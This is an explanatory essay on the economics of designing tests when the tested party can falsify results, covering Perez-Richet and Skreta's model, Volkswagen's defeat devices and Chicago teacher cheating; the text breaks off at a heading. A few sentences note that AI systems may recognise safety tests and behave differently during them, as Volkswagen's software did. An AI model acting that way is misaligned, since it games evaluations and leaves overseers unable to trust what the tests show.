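# Designing tests when the tested party can falsify the results

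## What a test is for when the tested party can tamper with it

In September 2026 the Japanese motor maker Nidec published the findings of a company investigation into a decade of its quality control. The investigation found 844 cases of misconduct. Most were unapproved changes to materials or manufacturing processes, but some were faked product tests (Kageyama, *Japanese motor-maker Nidec says probe found hundreds of quality control misconduct*, 2026).

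People test things to make decisions. A regulator decides whether a car may go on sale, a university decides whom to admit, and a supervisor decides whether a bank is sound. The tested party cares about the decision too, and often has some control over what the test measures. Carmakers have programmed engines to run cleaner during emissions tests, teachers drill pupils on the exam instead of the subject, and a bank facing a stress test may hide assets. A more precise instrument does not help much, because it measures the doctored input more precisely. Test design under falsification is the branch of economic theory that studies which test to choose when the designer expects tampering. Its central model comes from *Test Design under Falsification*, by the economists Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022).

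### The model

There are three parties. The agent is the tested party and wants approval whatever his true quality. The receiver sees the test result and approves or rejects. The designer sets the test in advance and wants what the receiver wants. The designer and receiver are often the same body. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency both sets the emissions test and decides which cars conform.

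The state, written *s*, is the true quality that the test tries to measure. Perez-Richet and Skreta measure it by what the receiver gains from approving, with rejection worth 0 to her. A car's state is how far its emissions fall below the legal limit, so it is negative for a car that exceeds the limit. If the receiver knew the state, she would approve whenever it was at least zero, which is her baseline standard. States that meet this standard are compliant, and the rest are noncompliant. Before the test, she knows only how states are distributed in the population. For the agent, approval is worth 1 and rejection 0, whatever the state.

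A test assigns each possible input a probability distribution over grades. Examples are "pass everything above 0.5" and "pass everything above 0.5 and a random fifth of the rest". The agent falsifies by feeding the test an input *t* that differs from the true state *s*. This does not change the state, and it costs the agent γ*c*(*t*|*s*). The function *c* is zero for an honest input and grows with the gap between *t* and *s*, while γ scales all the costs; the agent's gaming ability is 1/γ. The cost may consist of engineering work, expected fines, a damaged reputation, or discomfort at lying. Approval is worth 1 to the agent, so a cost can be compared directly with a change in the probability of approval. An agent who can make a −1 look like a +1 at a cost of 0.4 will do so if and only if it raises his chance of approval by more than 40 percentage points.

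The moves come in a fixed order:

1. The designer publishes the test.
2. The agent, who now knows how the test grades every input, chooses which states to falsify, as what, and how often.
3. Chance draws the state.
4. The test runs on whatever input the agent supplies, and everybody sees the grade.
5. The receiver works out the average state behind that grade, approves if it is above zero and rejects if it is below.

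Falsification is covert if the receiver cannot observe it, and overt if she learns its extent before she decides. Under overt falsification, she learns the agent's policy, for instance that he disguises three bad units in seven, but not which units he disguises. Under covert falsification, she still knows the test and the costs of falsification, so she works out how much to expect and discounts the grades accordingly. In equilibrium her expectation is correct, so she is not fooled on average, and the harm in this theory comes from blurred grades. However, she cannot react if the agent cheats more than she expected. Under overt falsification she can, and a grade loses value to her as the falsification behind it grows. This loss of value is called devaluation.

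The designer's one advantage is that she moves first and cannot change the test afterwards. When falsification is covert, this commitment is all she needs. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that she would gain nothing from also being able to bind the receiver to an approval rule. Without commitment, testing gets weaker. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) compares the two cases for an employer who keeps a worker of unknown quality on probation. Good workers always make an effort. Bad workers can imitate them, but doing so is a burden, and the employer learns something only as long as they don't find it worthwhile. If she tests only for failures, a bad worker weighs the burden of imitating against what he would lose by failing, so the better his prospects on probation, the gentler the test has to be to keep him from imitating. Without commitment, his prospects improve as time passes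 with no failure, and the test weakens. An employer who can commit keeps the test constant. She goes on withholding the job even when she is nearly certain that the worker is good and would rather hire him, because a worker who could count on being hired at that point would have had more reason to imitate from the first day.

### When one test is more informative than another

Test A is more informative than test B, by the usual definition, if someone who has A's results could produce B's by adding noise to them. This definition goes back to the statistician David Blackwell.

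Suppose test A passes 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones, and we then reverse each result with probability one quarter. Good candidates now pass 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time, and bad ones 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30%. A test B with pass rates of 70% and 30% is therefore less informative than A. No receiver can do better with B than with A, whatever she would lose from each kind of mistake, because she could add the same noise to A's results herself.

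Many pairs of tests cannot be ranked. Test C, for example, passes every good candidate and half the bad ones. Failing C proves that a candidate is bad, while no result on A proves whether a candidate is good or bad. But a good candidate is nine times as likely as a bad one to pass A, and only twice as likely to pass C. A receiver who mainly wants to avoid turning away good candidates may therefore prefer C, and one more worried about letting in bad ones may prefer A.

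Falsification changes a test's inputs, whereas Blackwell's noise enters after the test has run. Because of this difference, Perez-Richet and Skreta point out, a test with falsified inputs can serve the receiver better than the same test with honest ones. This can happen, for instance, when the pass mark is above the baseline standard and deserving agents cheat to pass.

### What counts as falsification

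Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, distinguish an agent's natural score, which he gets if he doesn't tamper with the measurement, from an altered score. Falsification is anything an agent does to produce an altered score, at a cost to himself and with no social benefit. For example, parents give a false address to get a child into a better school, and doctors manipulate their patients' priority on transplant waiting lists.

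Improvement differs from falsification because it changes the state. A carmaker that fits a better catalyst passes because the car is cleaner, which is what the receiver wanted. One activity can involve both. Perez-Richet and Skreta count teaching to the test as falsification, but a pupil who drills long division for an arithmetic exam also learns some arithmetic. Only the part of the score increase that exceeds the increase in skill is falsification. The basic model leaves out improvement because chance alone determines the state, so it can't be used to predict whether a hard exam makes pupils study.

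Any candidate can freely claim to be excellent. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024), in *Score-based mechanisms*, call such information soft, and call a score semi-hard if an agent can alter it only at a cost. Classic theories of evidence covered only two extremes: an agent either had a document and could show it freely, or did not have it and could not produce it at all. Most real tests fall between these extremes.

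In the model of *When to Request Evidence?* (2026), a test fully reveals the state to the agent, who can withhold the result but not falsify it. The receiver can believe any result she sees, but she has to interpret silence, which may come from an agent with a bad result or from one who never learned the state. When the agent can falsify, she always has a result but doesn't know whether the input that produced it was genuine.

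### A grader who wants approvals

Even without tampering, a test can be useless to the receiver if the wrong person designs it. In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor chooses what investigation to put before a judge. The arithmetic is the same for candidates and grades.

Of 100 candidates, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The receiver approves anyone who is at least 50% likely to be good. With no test she rejects everyone, and with a perfect test she approves the 30 good candidates. Someone who wants as many approvals as possible would instead choose a test that passes all 30 good candidates and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the 60 who pass are good, which just meets her threshold, so she approves them all. If the test passed one more bad candidate, fewer than half would be good and she would reject everyone.

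The receiver understands all of this and still does nothing wrong by following the grade. But the test doesn't increase her number of correct decisions. Without it, she gets 70 right by rejecting the 70 bad candidates. With it, she approves 30 good ones and rejects 40 bad ones, which again makes 70. The grader, meanwhile, gets twice as many approvals as a perfect test would have given.

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the grader cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it, so his only power is choosing the test. An agent who faces someone else's test can gain the same power by falsifying. Suppose the designer sides with the receiver and sets the perfect test, and the agent is a school that submits all 100 candidates and can disguise bad ones as good at no cost. If its falsification is overt, the school disguises 3/7 of the bad candidates, and the outcome is the same as above. Perez-Richet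 and Skreta derive this as the agent's best policy against a perfect pass-or-fail test. The school stops at 3/7 because the receiver would notice if it disguised more and would then reject every candidate who passed.

If the falsification is covert, the school has no reason to limit it. If the receiver approved passes, the school would disguise all 70, because nothing it does in secret can change what she thinks a pass is worth. She foresees this and approves nobody. The school therefore gets no approvals, instead of the 60 it would get if she could observe the falsification.

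### Why free and hidden falsification ruins every test

The collapse in the last example is a general result. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that when falsification is free and covert, no test helps the receiver, regardless of how many grades it has or where its pass mark lies. The argument has three steps.

1. The receiver cannot see falsification, so her response to each grade stays the same whatever the agent does. Every possible input therefore carries a fixed chance of approval.
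2. Falsification costs nothing, so the agent supplies whichever input carries the highest chance, whatever his state. All states end up with the same chance of approval, *p*.
3. A receiver who approves good and bad alike with probability *p* gains *p* times the average state in the population. She can do at least as well with no test, by approving everyone if that average is positive and no one if it is negative.

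If good candidates have a state of +1 and bad ones −1, and 30% are good, the average state is −0.4. Without further information, the decision maker therefore rejects everybody and gets 0, but she would get 0.3 per candidate if she knew each one's state. If 60% are good, she approves everybody and gets 0.2 per candidate, compared with 0.6 if she knew their states.

Each of the first two steps rests on one assumption, and a designer can try to break either. Suppose that falsification is still covert but costly to the agent. An agent then gains by passing off *s* as *t* only if *t*'s chance of approval exceeds *s*'s by more than the cost of falsifying. A rule with no such gap between any two states is falsification-proof. If making a bad candidate look good costs 0.4, the designer can approve good candidates 40% of the time and bad ones never. When 30% of candidates are good, the receiver gains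 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 per candidate. This is better than zero, but the rule rejects 60% of the good candidates. It also relies on bad candidates staying honest when their net gain from cheating would be exactly zero.

The other assumption that can be dropped is that falsification is secret. If the receiver learns how much falsification lies behind a grade, her response to the grade is no longer fixed, and step one fails. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when falsification is free, revealing the amount of falsification is the only way left to give her useful information.

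### What the designer has to decide

Because much of the design depends on the cost of falsification, a designer first needs to estimate that cost and how much falsification already occurs. If the falsification is covert, the designer next chooses the operational standard, which is the measured quality the test requires and can differ from the baseline standard. The designer then decides whether to approve some agents at random.

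In older theory, where misreporting is free, designers did not have to decide whether to insist on honest scores, because a rule under which everyone tells the truth can produce any achievable outcome. When falsification is costly, that equivalence can fail. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that requiring honesty can then reduce the designer's accuracy, while it spares agents the expense of cheating.

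When the receiver can detect falsification, the designer can also use the number and spacing of grades as tools. A designer who sets several tasks must choose them and their order. Other decisions concern who should do the grading, since schools grade their own students, sellers often pay their certifiers, and a tested party may be free to hide a bad result. People who run public AI leaderboards face several of these problems at once. Those who test AI systems for safety face another, because the system may recognise the test and behave differently during it.

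## Estimating how much falsification there is and what it costs

The theory assumes that the cost of falsification is known. In practice, the designer has to estimate both the cost and the amount of falsification, even though the agent doesn't want her to. She mostly has to rely on indirect evidence, such as a product that performs worse in use than on the test, or an unusually large number of scores just above the pass mark.

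### Comparing the test with ordinary use

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove three diesel cars around California with portable equipment that measured their exhaust. All three cars had passed US certification. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly rural route. The first two cars were under the limit when tested in the laboratory on the official test cycle. Cold engines usually emit more, but the road tests began with warm ones, so cold starts can't explain the difference.

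According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The study that exposed them was cheap, with a project award of about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

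Three cars are enough to raise an alarm, but too few to estimate how common falsification is. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares cars' real fuel consumption with their official laboratory ratings, using the fuel-card records of 266,000 Dutch drivers, mostly in company cars. The records include the litres bought and the odometer reading at each fill-up, which together give the car's real consumption. A car rated at 4 litres per 100 km that burns 6 has a gap of 50%. The average gap was about 12% for the oldest cars in the data and almost 55% for those released in 2014.

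Some of that gap is not falsification, because people drive differently from the way cars are driven in laboratory tests. Reynaert and Sallee therefore relied on how the gap changed over time. It was fairly stable until 2007, when the European Union announced limits on carbon emissions, which follow directly from fuel consumption. It then rose steeply for every large carmaker. They also considered whether people drive less carefully when fuel costs them less per kilometre. If so, the gap should have been larger and faster-growing for diesels, which use less fuel, but it was not. Allowing for the age of the cars reduced the estimated rise from 41 to 34 percentage points. They conclude that about 65% of the improvement in official ratings since the policy began was false.

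A comparison like this measures how misleading the test is, but it doesn't show how the agent produced the gap. Carmakers could tape over a test car's seams, overinflate its tyres or remove its side mirrors, and the European rules did not expressly forbid modifying the car. They could also fit technology that happened to do well on the test cycle.

In *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), the High Court in London ruled that a prohibited defeat device must sense the test and have the purpose of making the emissions controls work better during it. The claimants therefore could not win just by showing that the controls worked less well on the road. The court also found road-test data hard to interpret and was not entirely satisfied with any method of isolating the effect of one engine setting. Leigh Day (2026), a law firm for the claimants, counts three of the 20 sample vehicles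 as having contained prohibited devices. *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) reports that the firm intends to seek permission to appeal.

A designer who only wants to know how much to discount a grade can use the gap whatever its cause. But to fine the agent, she may also have to prove the purpose behind the gap, so a large gap does not guarantee a large expected fine.

### Looking for suspicious answers

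Pupils' ability outside an exam is harder to record than a car's performance on the road, so investigators look for cheating in the answers themselves. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, examined pupils' answers to every question on a multiple-choice test taken in Chicago between 1993 and 2000. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4–5% of the city's elementary classrooms each year.

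Jacob and Levitt combined two kinds of evidence. The first is a jump in scores that doesn't last. A teacher who alters answer sheets raises this year's scores without teaching the pupils anything, so they gain unusually little the year after. They ranked classrooms by average gain on a scale from 0 to 1, then added the square of this year's rank to the square of one minus next year's. A classroom ranked 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. A good teacher's classroom that ranks 0.95 and then 0.50 gets 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

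The other evidence is in the pupils' answers. A teacher in a hurry changes the answers to the same run of questions on many sheets, which leaves a block of identical answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for these blocks. They also looked for classes whose answers were unusually similar overall, for similarity concentrated in a few questions, and for pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

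Strange answers and strange score changes can each arise by chance, so the estimate depends on how often they occur together. Over most of the range, classrooms with stranger answers were only slightly more likely to have strange score changes, but among those with the very strangest answers the likelihood rose sharply. Jacob and Levitt extended the trend from the ordinary classrooms and counted the excess over it as cheating. Suppose the trend predicts that 60 of the 1,000 classrooms with the most suspicious answers will also have extreme score changes, and 280 do. The estimate is then 220 cheating classrooms, although nobody can say which of the 280 they are. Depending on the cutoffs, Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating occurred on 1.1–2.1% of individual subject tests, and on at least one of the four tests in 3.4–5.6% of classrooms.

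To estimate how much cheating their method missed, the researchers altered real answer sheets. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of a class, the method detected the cheating 4% of the time. When they corrected six for half the class, it detected just under 60%. Moderate cheating is hard to detect because ordinary scores vary so much from year to year. The method also can't be expected to catch a teacher who gives pupils extra time. But it seldom flags honest teachers. It flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who raised scores by six questions for half the class.

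### Retests and unannounced checks

In spring 2002 the Chicago schools let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that ruled out cheating. The table shows the average reading gain since the previous year, in points on the test's scale.

| Classrooms | Gain on the official test | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
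| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains and ordinary answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Any group picked for exceptional scores tends to do worse the next time, because some of its members were lucky. But the classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers (third row) kept their gains in reading and lost only 3.3 points in maths. The prime suspects lost 16.2 points in reading and 10.7 in maths, so luck is a poor explanation for their first results.

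Retesting classrooms suspected of cheating checks the suspicions, but it does not show how common cheating is. Estimating that requires retesting a large random sample of classrooms. Chicago retested 24 randomly chosen classrooms, in one subject each. If 1–2% of subject tests involve cheating, a sample of that size will probably contain no cases.

A retest also misses anything that works equally well the second time. Pupils who have drilled the format of an exam will do well on a retest in the same format, even an unannounced one. An unannounced check catches an agent who prepares specially for the test day, for instance by submitting a hand-picked sample, but Volkswagen's software recognised the test without any warning. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes two routine checks on cars already in use, neither of which found the problem.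 Manufacturers had to retest some of their own cars, and the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its laboratory, some of them chosen at random. A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it might require additional tests to look for defeat devices. AI systems that can recognise a test pose the same difficulty.

### Bunching just above the pass mark

When approval depends on a pass mark, a designer can estimate falsification by looking for too few scores just below the mark and too many at or just above it. Suppose the pass mark is 60, and a smooth curve fitted to the rest of the distribution predicts 20 candidates at every score near it. The actual counts are 12 at each score from 55 to 59 and 60 at the pass mark itself. Forty candidates are missing below the mark and there are 40 extra at it, so the designer estimates that 40 people falsified their results.

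The width of the hole is also evidence about the cost of falsification. Some candidates thought it worthwhile to add five points, but none thought it worthwhile to add six. If approval is worth 1 to every candidate and passing is the only way to get it, then adding six points costs every candidate about 1 or more, while adding five costs at most 1 for 8 candidates in 20.

This reading assumes that the extra candidates cheated, but candidates who studied just hard enough to pass would produce the same pattern, as would a carmaker that fitted just enough catalyst to comply. Bunching also doesn't reveal anyone who falsifies a result to well above the pass mark, and it requires a sharp threshold. The European fuel rule limited each carmaker's average across all the cars it sold, so individual models had no pass mark to bunch at, and Reynaert and Sallee could not use this kind of evidence.

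Even when scores don't spike at a threshold, its effect can be visible in whom people cheat for. Chicago put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading. Jacob and Levitt found that teachers cheated most for pupils who had scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally the year before, whom a few altered answers could lift over the norm.

### What the cost is made of

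Whether the prospect of a penalty deters an agent depends on the cost he expects when he decides, compared with what approval is worth to him. The penalties actually imposed can be a bad guide to that expected cost. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones in the United States, or about $7,300 for each car. Its fines and compensation worldwide had passed €32 billion by July 2026, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, and Volkswagen's *Annual Report 2025* lists another €4.0 billion of possible liabilities from the affair.

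Nobody at Volkswagen seems to have expected the matter to cost this much. The company's *Key events*, a self-interested source, claims that the people preparing its 2014 accounts still thought they could resolve it "with comparatively little expense". Precedent would have supported them. Yacobucci lists defeat-device cases going back to 1973, and in one of the larger ones Honda paid $267 million in 1998. A one-in-ten chance of a penalty that size is an expected cost of about $45 for each of Volkswagen's 590,000 American cars.

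The effort of cheating is harder to value in money, but teachers' behaviour gives some idea of it. Chicago teachers with two grades in one room had to give two tests with different answers, which makes cheating more trouble. Jacob and Levitt found cheating 65% less likely in such classrooms. Their method works badly on small groups, which may account for part of the difference, though they control for class size. Cheating was about 50% more likely where teachers gave the test to their own pupils.

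Small changes in the stakes also increased cheating. When Chicago began putting schools on probation, cheating on a given subject test rose by 0.43 percentage points in classrooms one standard deviation below average, from a base rate of 1.1% across all classrooms. It rose by a further 0.65 points when the city stopped promoting pupils who failed. Yet no elementary school on probation suffered the threatened penalty of having its staff replaced or reassigned. A fair number of teachers must have been nearly willing to cheat before the stakes rose.

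None of this measures the cost of falsification directly. If an agent falsifies, the designer learns only that the agent's cost is below his gain. An agent who stays honest may face a cost above his gain, or may never have considered cheating. To estimate the cost, the designer also has to know what approval is worth to the agent.

### Why the shape of the cost matters

Two agents who face the same average cost can falsify in quite different ways if their costs change differently with the size of the lie. Test-cheating software is expensive to develop and cheap to use, so a large lie costs little more than a small one. By contrast, Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a lie of size *x* that the authorities detect with probability π*x* and punish with a fine of φ*x* + φ₀. The expected fine is π*x*(φ*x* + φ₀), which grows faster than the lie because a bigger lie is more likely to be detected and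 draws a larger fine.

The table compares a set-up cost of 0.30 plus 0.05 per unit with an expected fine where π = 0.1 and φ = φ₀ = 0.5. Approval is worth 1.

| Size of the lie | Cost with software | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.50 |

If everyone who reaches the pass mark is approved and everyone below it is rejected, the fine deters any agent who is more than 4 units short. The software is worth buying for agents up to 14 units short, so some very bad ones get through. Now suppose the test is less decisive, and reaching the mark raises the chance of approval by only 20 percentage points. Nobody would buy the software for that, but an agent 1 unit short would still risk the fine. A designer therefore has to worry about agents far below the mark if they can buy software, and about agents just below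 it if she relies on the fine. Returns to falsification are increasing with the software and decreasing with the fine, and this distinction also affects whether she should insist on honest scores.

The shape of the cost curve also limits how far an estimate can be extrapolated, because bunching is mostly evidence about the cost of small lies. Suppose a designer sees that a lie of 1 unit costs 0.35. If she multiplies by four, she will expect a lie of 4 units to cost 1.40 and think she is safe from it, but with the software it costs 0.50.

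### When agents adapt to the detector

Estimates of falsification usually start with the number of cases caught and adjust for the share the detector misses. That share changes once the tested parties know what the detector looks for. Jacob and Levitt simulated changes to six answers per student for half the students in a class. Their detection rate fell from nearly 60% to 34% when they scattered the changes across the answer sheets instead of altering one block.

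Suppose 5% of classrooms cheat in this way. A detector that catches 60% of them flags 3% of all classrooms, and dividing by 0.6 correctly gives 5%. If the teachers then learn to scatter their changes, the detector flags only 1.7%. An analyst who still divides by 0.6 gets 2.8% and reports that cheating has nearly halved, although the true rate is still 5%.

Stricter testing can make falsification harder to estimate. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model of probation, an employer who tests for failures too intensively drives bad workers to imitate good ones. The failures then stop, and someone counting them would wrongly conclude that no bad workers were left.

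A designer can guard against this by regularly retesting a random sample with a method the agents cannot prepare for in the same way, and using the results to re-estimate how much falsification her detector misses. The sample has to be large if falsification is rare, and agents will eventually adapt to the new method too.

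## Setting the pass mark when falsification cannot be seen

When agents can falsify in secret, the designer usually does better with a pass mark above the baseline standard, because some agents below the baseline would find it worthwhile to fake their way up to it. If agents were honest, no mark would serve the receiver better than the baseline itself. With the higher mark, some agents who meet the baseline have to cheat to pass, and Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that the best test relies on their doing so.

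In this example, agents' states are spread evenly from −3 to 2, and the 40% with states above 0 are compliant. An agent can make his state look higher but not lower, and making it look *x* higher reduces his payoff by γ*x*/(1 + *x*). Bigger lies reduce it more, but each extra unit reduces it by less than the one before, as with cheating software. The average state is −0.5, so a receiver with no information rejects everyone and gets 0. If she knew every state, she would approve only the compliant agents, whose average state is 1, and get 0.40 per agent in the population.

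### Raising the pass mark

Suppose first that γ is 2. A lie of 1 unit then reduces the agent's payoff by 1, which is exactly what approval adds. With a pass mark of 0, every agent whose state is above −1 passes, and the noncompliant ones do so by falsifying. Those who pass have an average state of 0.5, so the receiver still gains from approving them, but she gets only 0.30 per agent.

If the designer moves the pass mark to 1, agents between 0 and 1 falsify their inputs to reach it, because they lose less by falsifying than they gain from approval. Agents below 0 would lose more than 1, which is more than approval is worth, so they submit honest inputs. The receiver approves exactly the compliant agents and gets the full 0.40.

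Agents spend the same amount on falsification under both marks, an average of about 0.12 across the whole population, but different agents falsify. With the mark at 0, the falsifiers have states between −1 and 0, and the receiver wants to reject them. With the mark at 1, they have states between 0 and 1, and she wants to approve them. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this second kind of falsification productive, because it raises the approval rate of compliant agents without raising that of noncompliant ones.

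The burden is very uneven. An agent with a state of 0.1 gives up 0.95 to get an approval worth 1, while an agent with a state of 1 gives up nothing. Agents who barely deserve approval get it but keep almost none of its value.

The designer chose the operational standard *ŝ* so that γ*c*(*ŝ*|0) = 1, which makes it the highest mark that an agent exactly at the baseline would be willing to lie to reach. All compliant agents, and only they, are then willing to tell whatever lie they need to reach the mark. This reasoning requires only that bigger lies cost more, so it applies to fines as well as to software. With the expected fine from the previous section, a lie of 4 units costs exactly 1, so the pass mark belongs 4 units above the baseline. However, such a mark exists only if the population contains some agents that good.

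### Why the designer cannot assume honesty

When misreporting is free, designers can limit themselves to rules under which agents report honestly. Economists call this result the revelation principle. If a rule leads agents to lie in a predictable way, the designer can instead ask for the truth and treat each agent as that rule would have treated his lie. Agents then get the same outcomes as before and have no reason to lie.

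When lying is costly, this argument can fail. Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives a small example. Pam wants to sell Beth a crate of produce, which may be fresh, decent or rotten. Beth wants to accept fresh and decent crates and refuse rotten ones, but she can judge only by appearance. A sale is worth 20 to Pam. She can use dyes and scents to make a decent crate look fresh for 10, a rotten crate look decent for 10, or a rotten crate look fresh for 30.

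If Beth accepts every crate that looks at least decent, Pam will spend 10 to dye a rotten crate and sell it. Beth should instead accept only crates that look fresh. Pam will then gain from dyeing a decent crate but not a rotten one, so Beth gets exactly the crates she wants.

Suppose Beth now tries to spare Pam the dye by accepting crates that look decent, since she would have accepted the decent crates dyed anyway. Making a rotten crate look fresh costs 30, which was too expensive for Pam. Now she only has to make it look decent, which costs 10.

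Kephart describes this as the smallest example of its kind. With only two states, there is no state in between, and Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the designer can then restrict herself to tests that nobody wants to falsify. With more states, that restriction can reduce the receiver's accuracy. Lacker and Weinberg showed in 1989 that a risk-sharing contract that induces falsification may do better than the best one that doesn't. As far as Perez-Richet and Skreta know, though, nobody before them had worked out an optimal mechanism that induces falsification.

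### When a higher mark is not enough

Now suppose γ falls to 1.3. A lie of 3 units then lowers an agent's payoff by 0.975. If the receiver approved everyone who passed, even the worst agent would find it worthwhile to reach a pass mark of 0, so she would approve the whole population and lose 0.5 per agent. In equilibrium she approves 87% of those who pass, and only agents above −2 find falsification worthwhile. The test still has no value to her, because those who pass have an average state of zero.

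Raising the mark to its maximum of 2 helps but doesn't solve the problem. Agents as low as −1.33 still find it worthwhile to reach the mark, and the receiver gets 0.22. The designer cannot set the mark higher because no agent in the population is better than 2.

She can, however, make falsification less attractive by giving agents who don't reach the mark some chance of approval. An agent who already has a 30% chance gains only 70 percentage points by reaching a mark that guarantees approval. The optimal test uses this idea and has two parts:

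- It approves any input of *ŝ* or more with a top probability *p*.
- It approves an input *s* below *ŝ* with probability *p* − γ*c*(*ŝ*|*s*), or never if that number is negative.

The formula gives each agent just enough chance of approval to make honesty as good as faking the operational standard. With γ = 1.3, the best choice is *ŝ* = 2 and *p* = 1. The test then always approves an input of 2, and it approves an input of 1 with probability 35%, an input of 0 with 13% and an input of −1 with 2.5%. It rejects every input below −1.33. An agent at −1 who faked a 2 would raise his chance by 97.5 percentage points at a cost of 0.975, and an agent at 1 who did so would raise his by 65 points at a cost of 0.65, so both are indifferent between faking and honesty.

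In the equilibrium that Perez-Richet and Skreta select, compliant agents resolve this indifference by faking a 2, which guarantees approval, while noncompliant agents stay honest and take their small chance. The receiver gets about 0.39, nearly what she would get if she knew every state. If the compliant agents also stayed honest, she would get only 0.21.

### The three cost regions

The theorem gives the best operational standard and the best top probability for every level of costs. The operational standard should be the highest state that an agent at the baseline could fake at a cost of 1 or less. If he could fake every state for less than 1, the standard should be the highest state in the population.

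The top probability depends on a second benchmark, *s*₀, which is the lowest state for which the receiver would be willing to approve everyone above it. In the example *s*₀ is −2, because states from −2 to 2 average zero. The best *p* equals the cost of faking the highest state from *s*₀, or 1 if that cost is more than 1. The table shows the consequences.

| Cost of falsification | γ in the example | Operational standard | Top probability | Who gets approval |
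|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.5 or more | 1/(γ − 1) | 1 | All compliant agents and nobody else |
| Intermediate | 1.25 to 1.5 | 2 | 1 | All compliant agents and a few noncompliant ones |
| Low | Below 1.25 | 2 | 0.8γ | Most compliant agents and some noncompliant ones |

In the high-cost region, the designer can use either the formula or a plain pass mark at *ŝ*, since both lead to the same approvals. In the other two regions, she has to approve some inputs at random.

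At γ = 1 the costs are low. Faking a 2 from −2 costs 0.8, so the test approves an input of 2 with probability 0.8, and compliant agents fail one time in five. The receiver gets about 0.31. Raising *p* would reject fewer agents who deserve approval, but it would leave the receiver worse off. If the designer raised *p* to 0.9, she would have to raise the chances of agents above −2 by the same 10 percentage points to keep them from changing their behaviour. Their average state is zero, so the receiver would gain nothing from these extra approvals. Agents below −2, who had no chance before, would now sometimes be approved, and the receiver would lose from that. With *p* = 1 the receiver would get only 0.22.

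Lowering *p* below 0.8 would also hurt her. The agents with some chance of approval would then all have states above a cutoff higher than −2, and their average state would be positive, so she would want to increase their chance of approval by raising *p*.

These results assume that the average state in the population is negative. If it is zero or more, the low-cost region disappears and a top probability of 1 is always best, because a receiver who would approve everyone without a test has no reason to turn away her best applicants.

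### Why no other test does better

The theorem covers every possible test, including ones with many grades or unusual rules. The proof starts by reducing the grades to two. When falsification is covert, the receiver's response to each grade is fixed, so the designer can replace each grade with the response it leads to, "approve" or "reject", without changing anybody's incentives.

In any such test, some input *t* has the highest chance of approval, *p*. Suppose for now that *t* is compliant and that an agent at the baseline could find it worthwhile to fake it. We can replace the test with one from the family above, using *t* as the operational standard and *p* as the top probability. Every compliant agent is then approved with probability *p*. No agent could exceed *p* under the old test, so no compliant agent's chance falls.

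A noncompliant agent is no more likely to be approved under the new test than under the old one. Under the old test he could have faked *t*, for a payoff of *p* − γ*c*(*t*|*s*) after falsification costs. Whatever he chose was at least as good for him, so his chance of approval was at least that number. The new test approves him with exactly that probability, or never if the number is negative. The receiver therefore approves at least as many compliant agents as before and no more noncompliant ones. The designer only has to find the best *ŝ* and *p*. A higher standard makes noncompliant agents less likely to be approved, so she raises it until meeting it is barely worthwhile for an agent at the baseline, or until it reaches the highest state.

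This argument relies on two assumptions about costs. One, which Perez-Richet and Skreta call the upward triangular inequality, is that a large lie never costs more than two smaller lies that add up to it. The example satisfies this condition, since a lie of 2 units costs 0.67γ and two lies of 1 unit cost 0.5γ each. A fine that grows faster than the lie violates it. Under the fine used earlier, lies of 2 and 4 units cost 0.30 and 1.00. The formula would reject an agent 4 units short of the standard but approve an input 2 units short with probability 0.7. The agent could then lie by 2 units at a cost of 0.30, for a net gain of 0.40. A plain pass mark is still safe if costs are high, but the designer cannot use the formula to set the approval probabilities below it.

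The other condition, costlier-to-top, concerns downward lies. It requires that faking the highest state from the baseline costs at least as much as faking the lowest state worth faking. Without it, a designer might do better with a test that approves only a very bad input, which deserving agents would have to imitate. The example would violate this condition if lowering one's state cost as much as raising it, because −3 is further from 0 than 2 is. But *Supplement to Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) proves that the same test remains optimal without the condition if agents can only falsify upwards.

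Other tests are also optimal, but all of them involve falsification. The supplement describes every optimal test that leaves agents as well off as this one does. The designer can treat compliant inputs below the standard more harshly, for example by rejecting them all, but can change almost nothing else. In all of these tests, compliant agents below the standard falsify up to it. Agents falsify more under any other optimal test.

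### Who gains when falsification becomes more expensive
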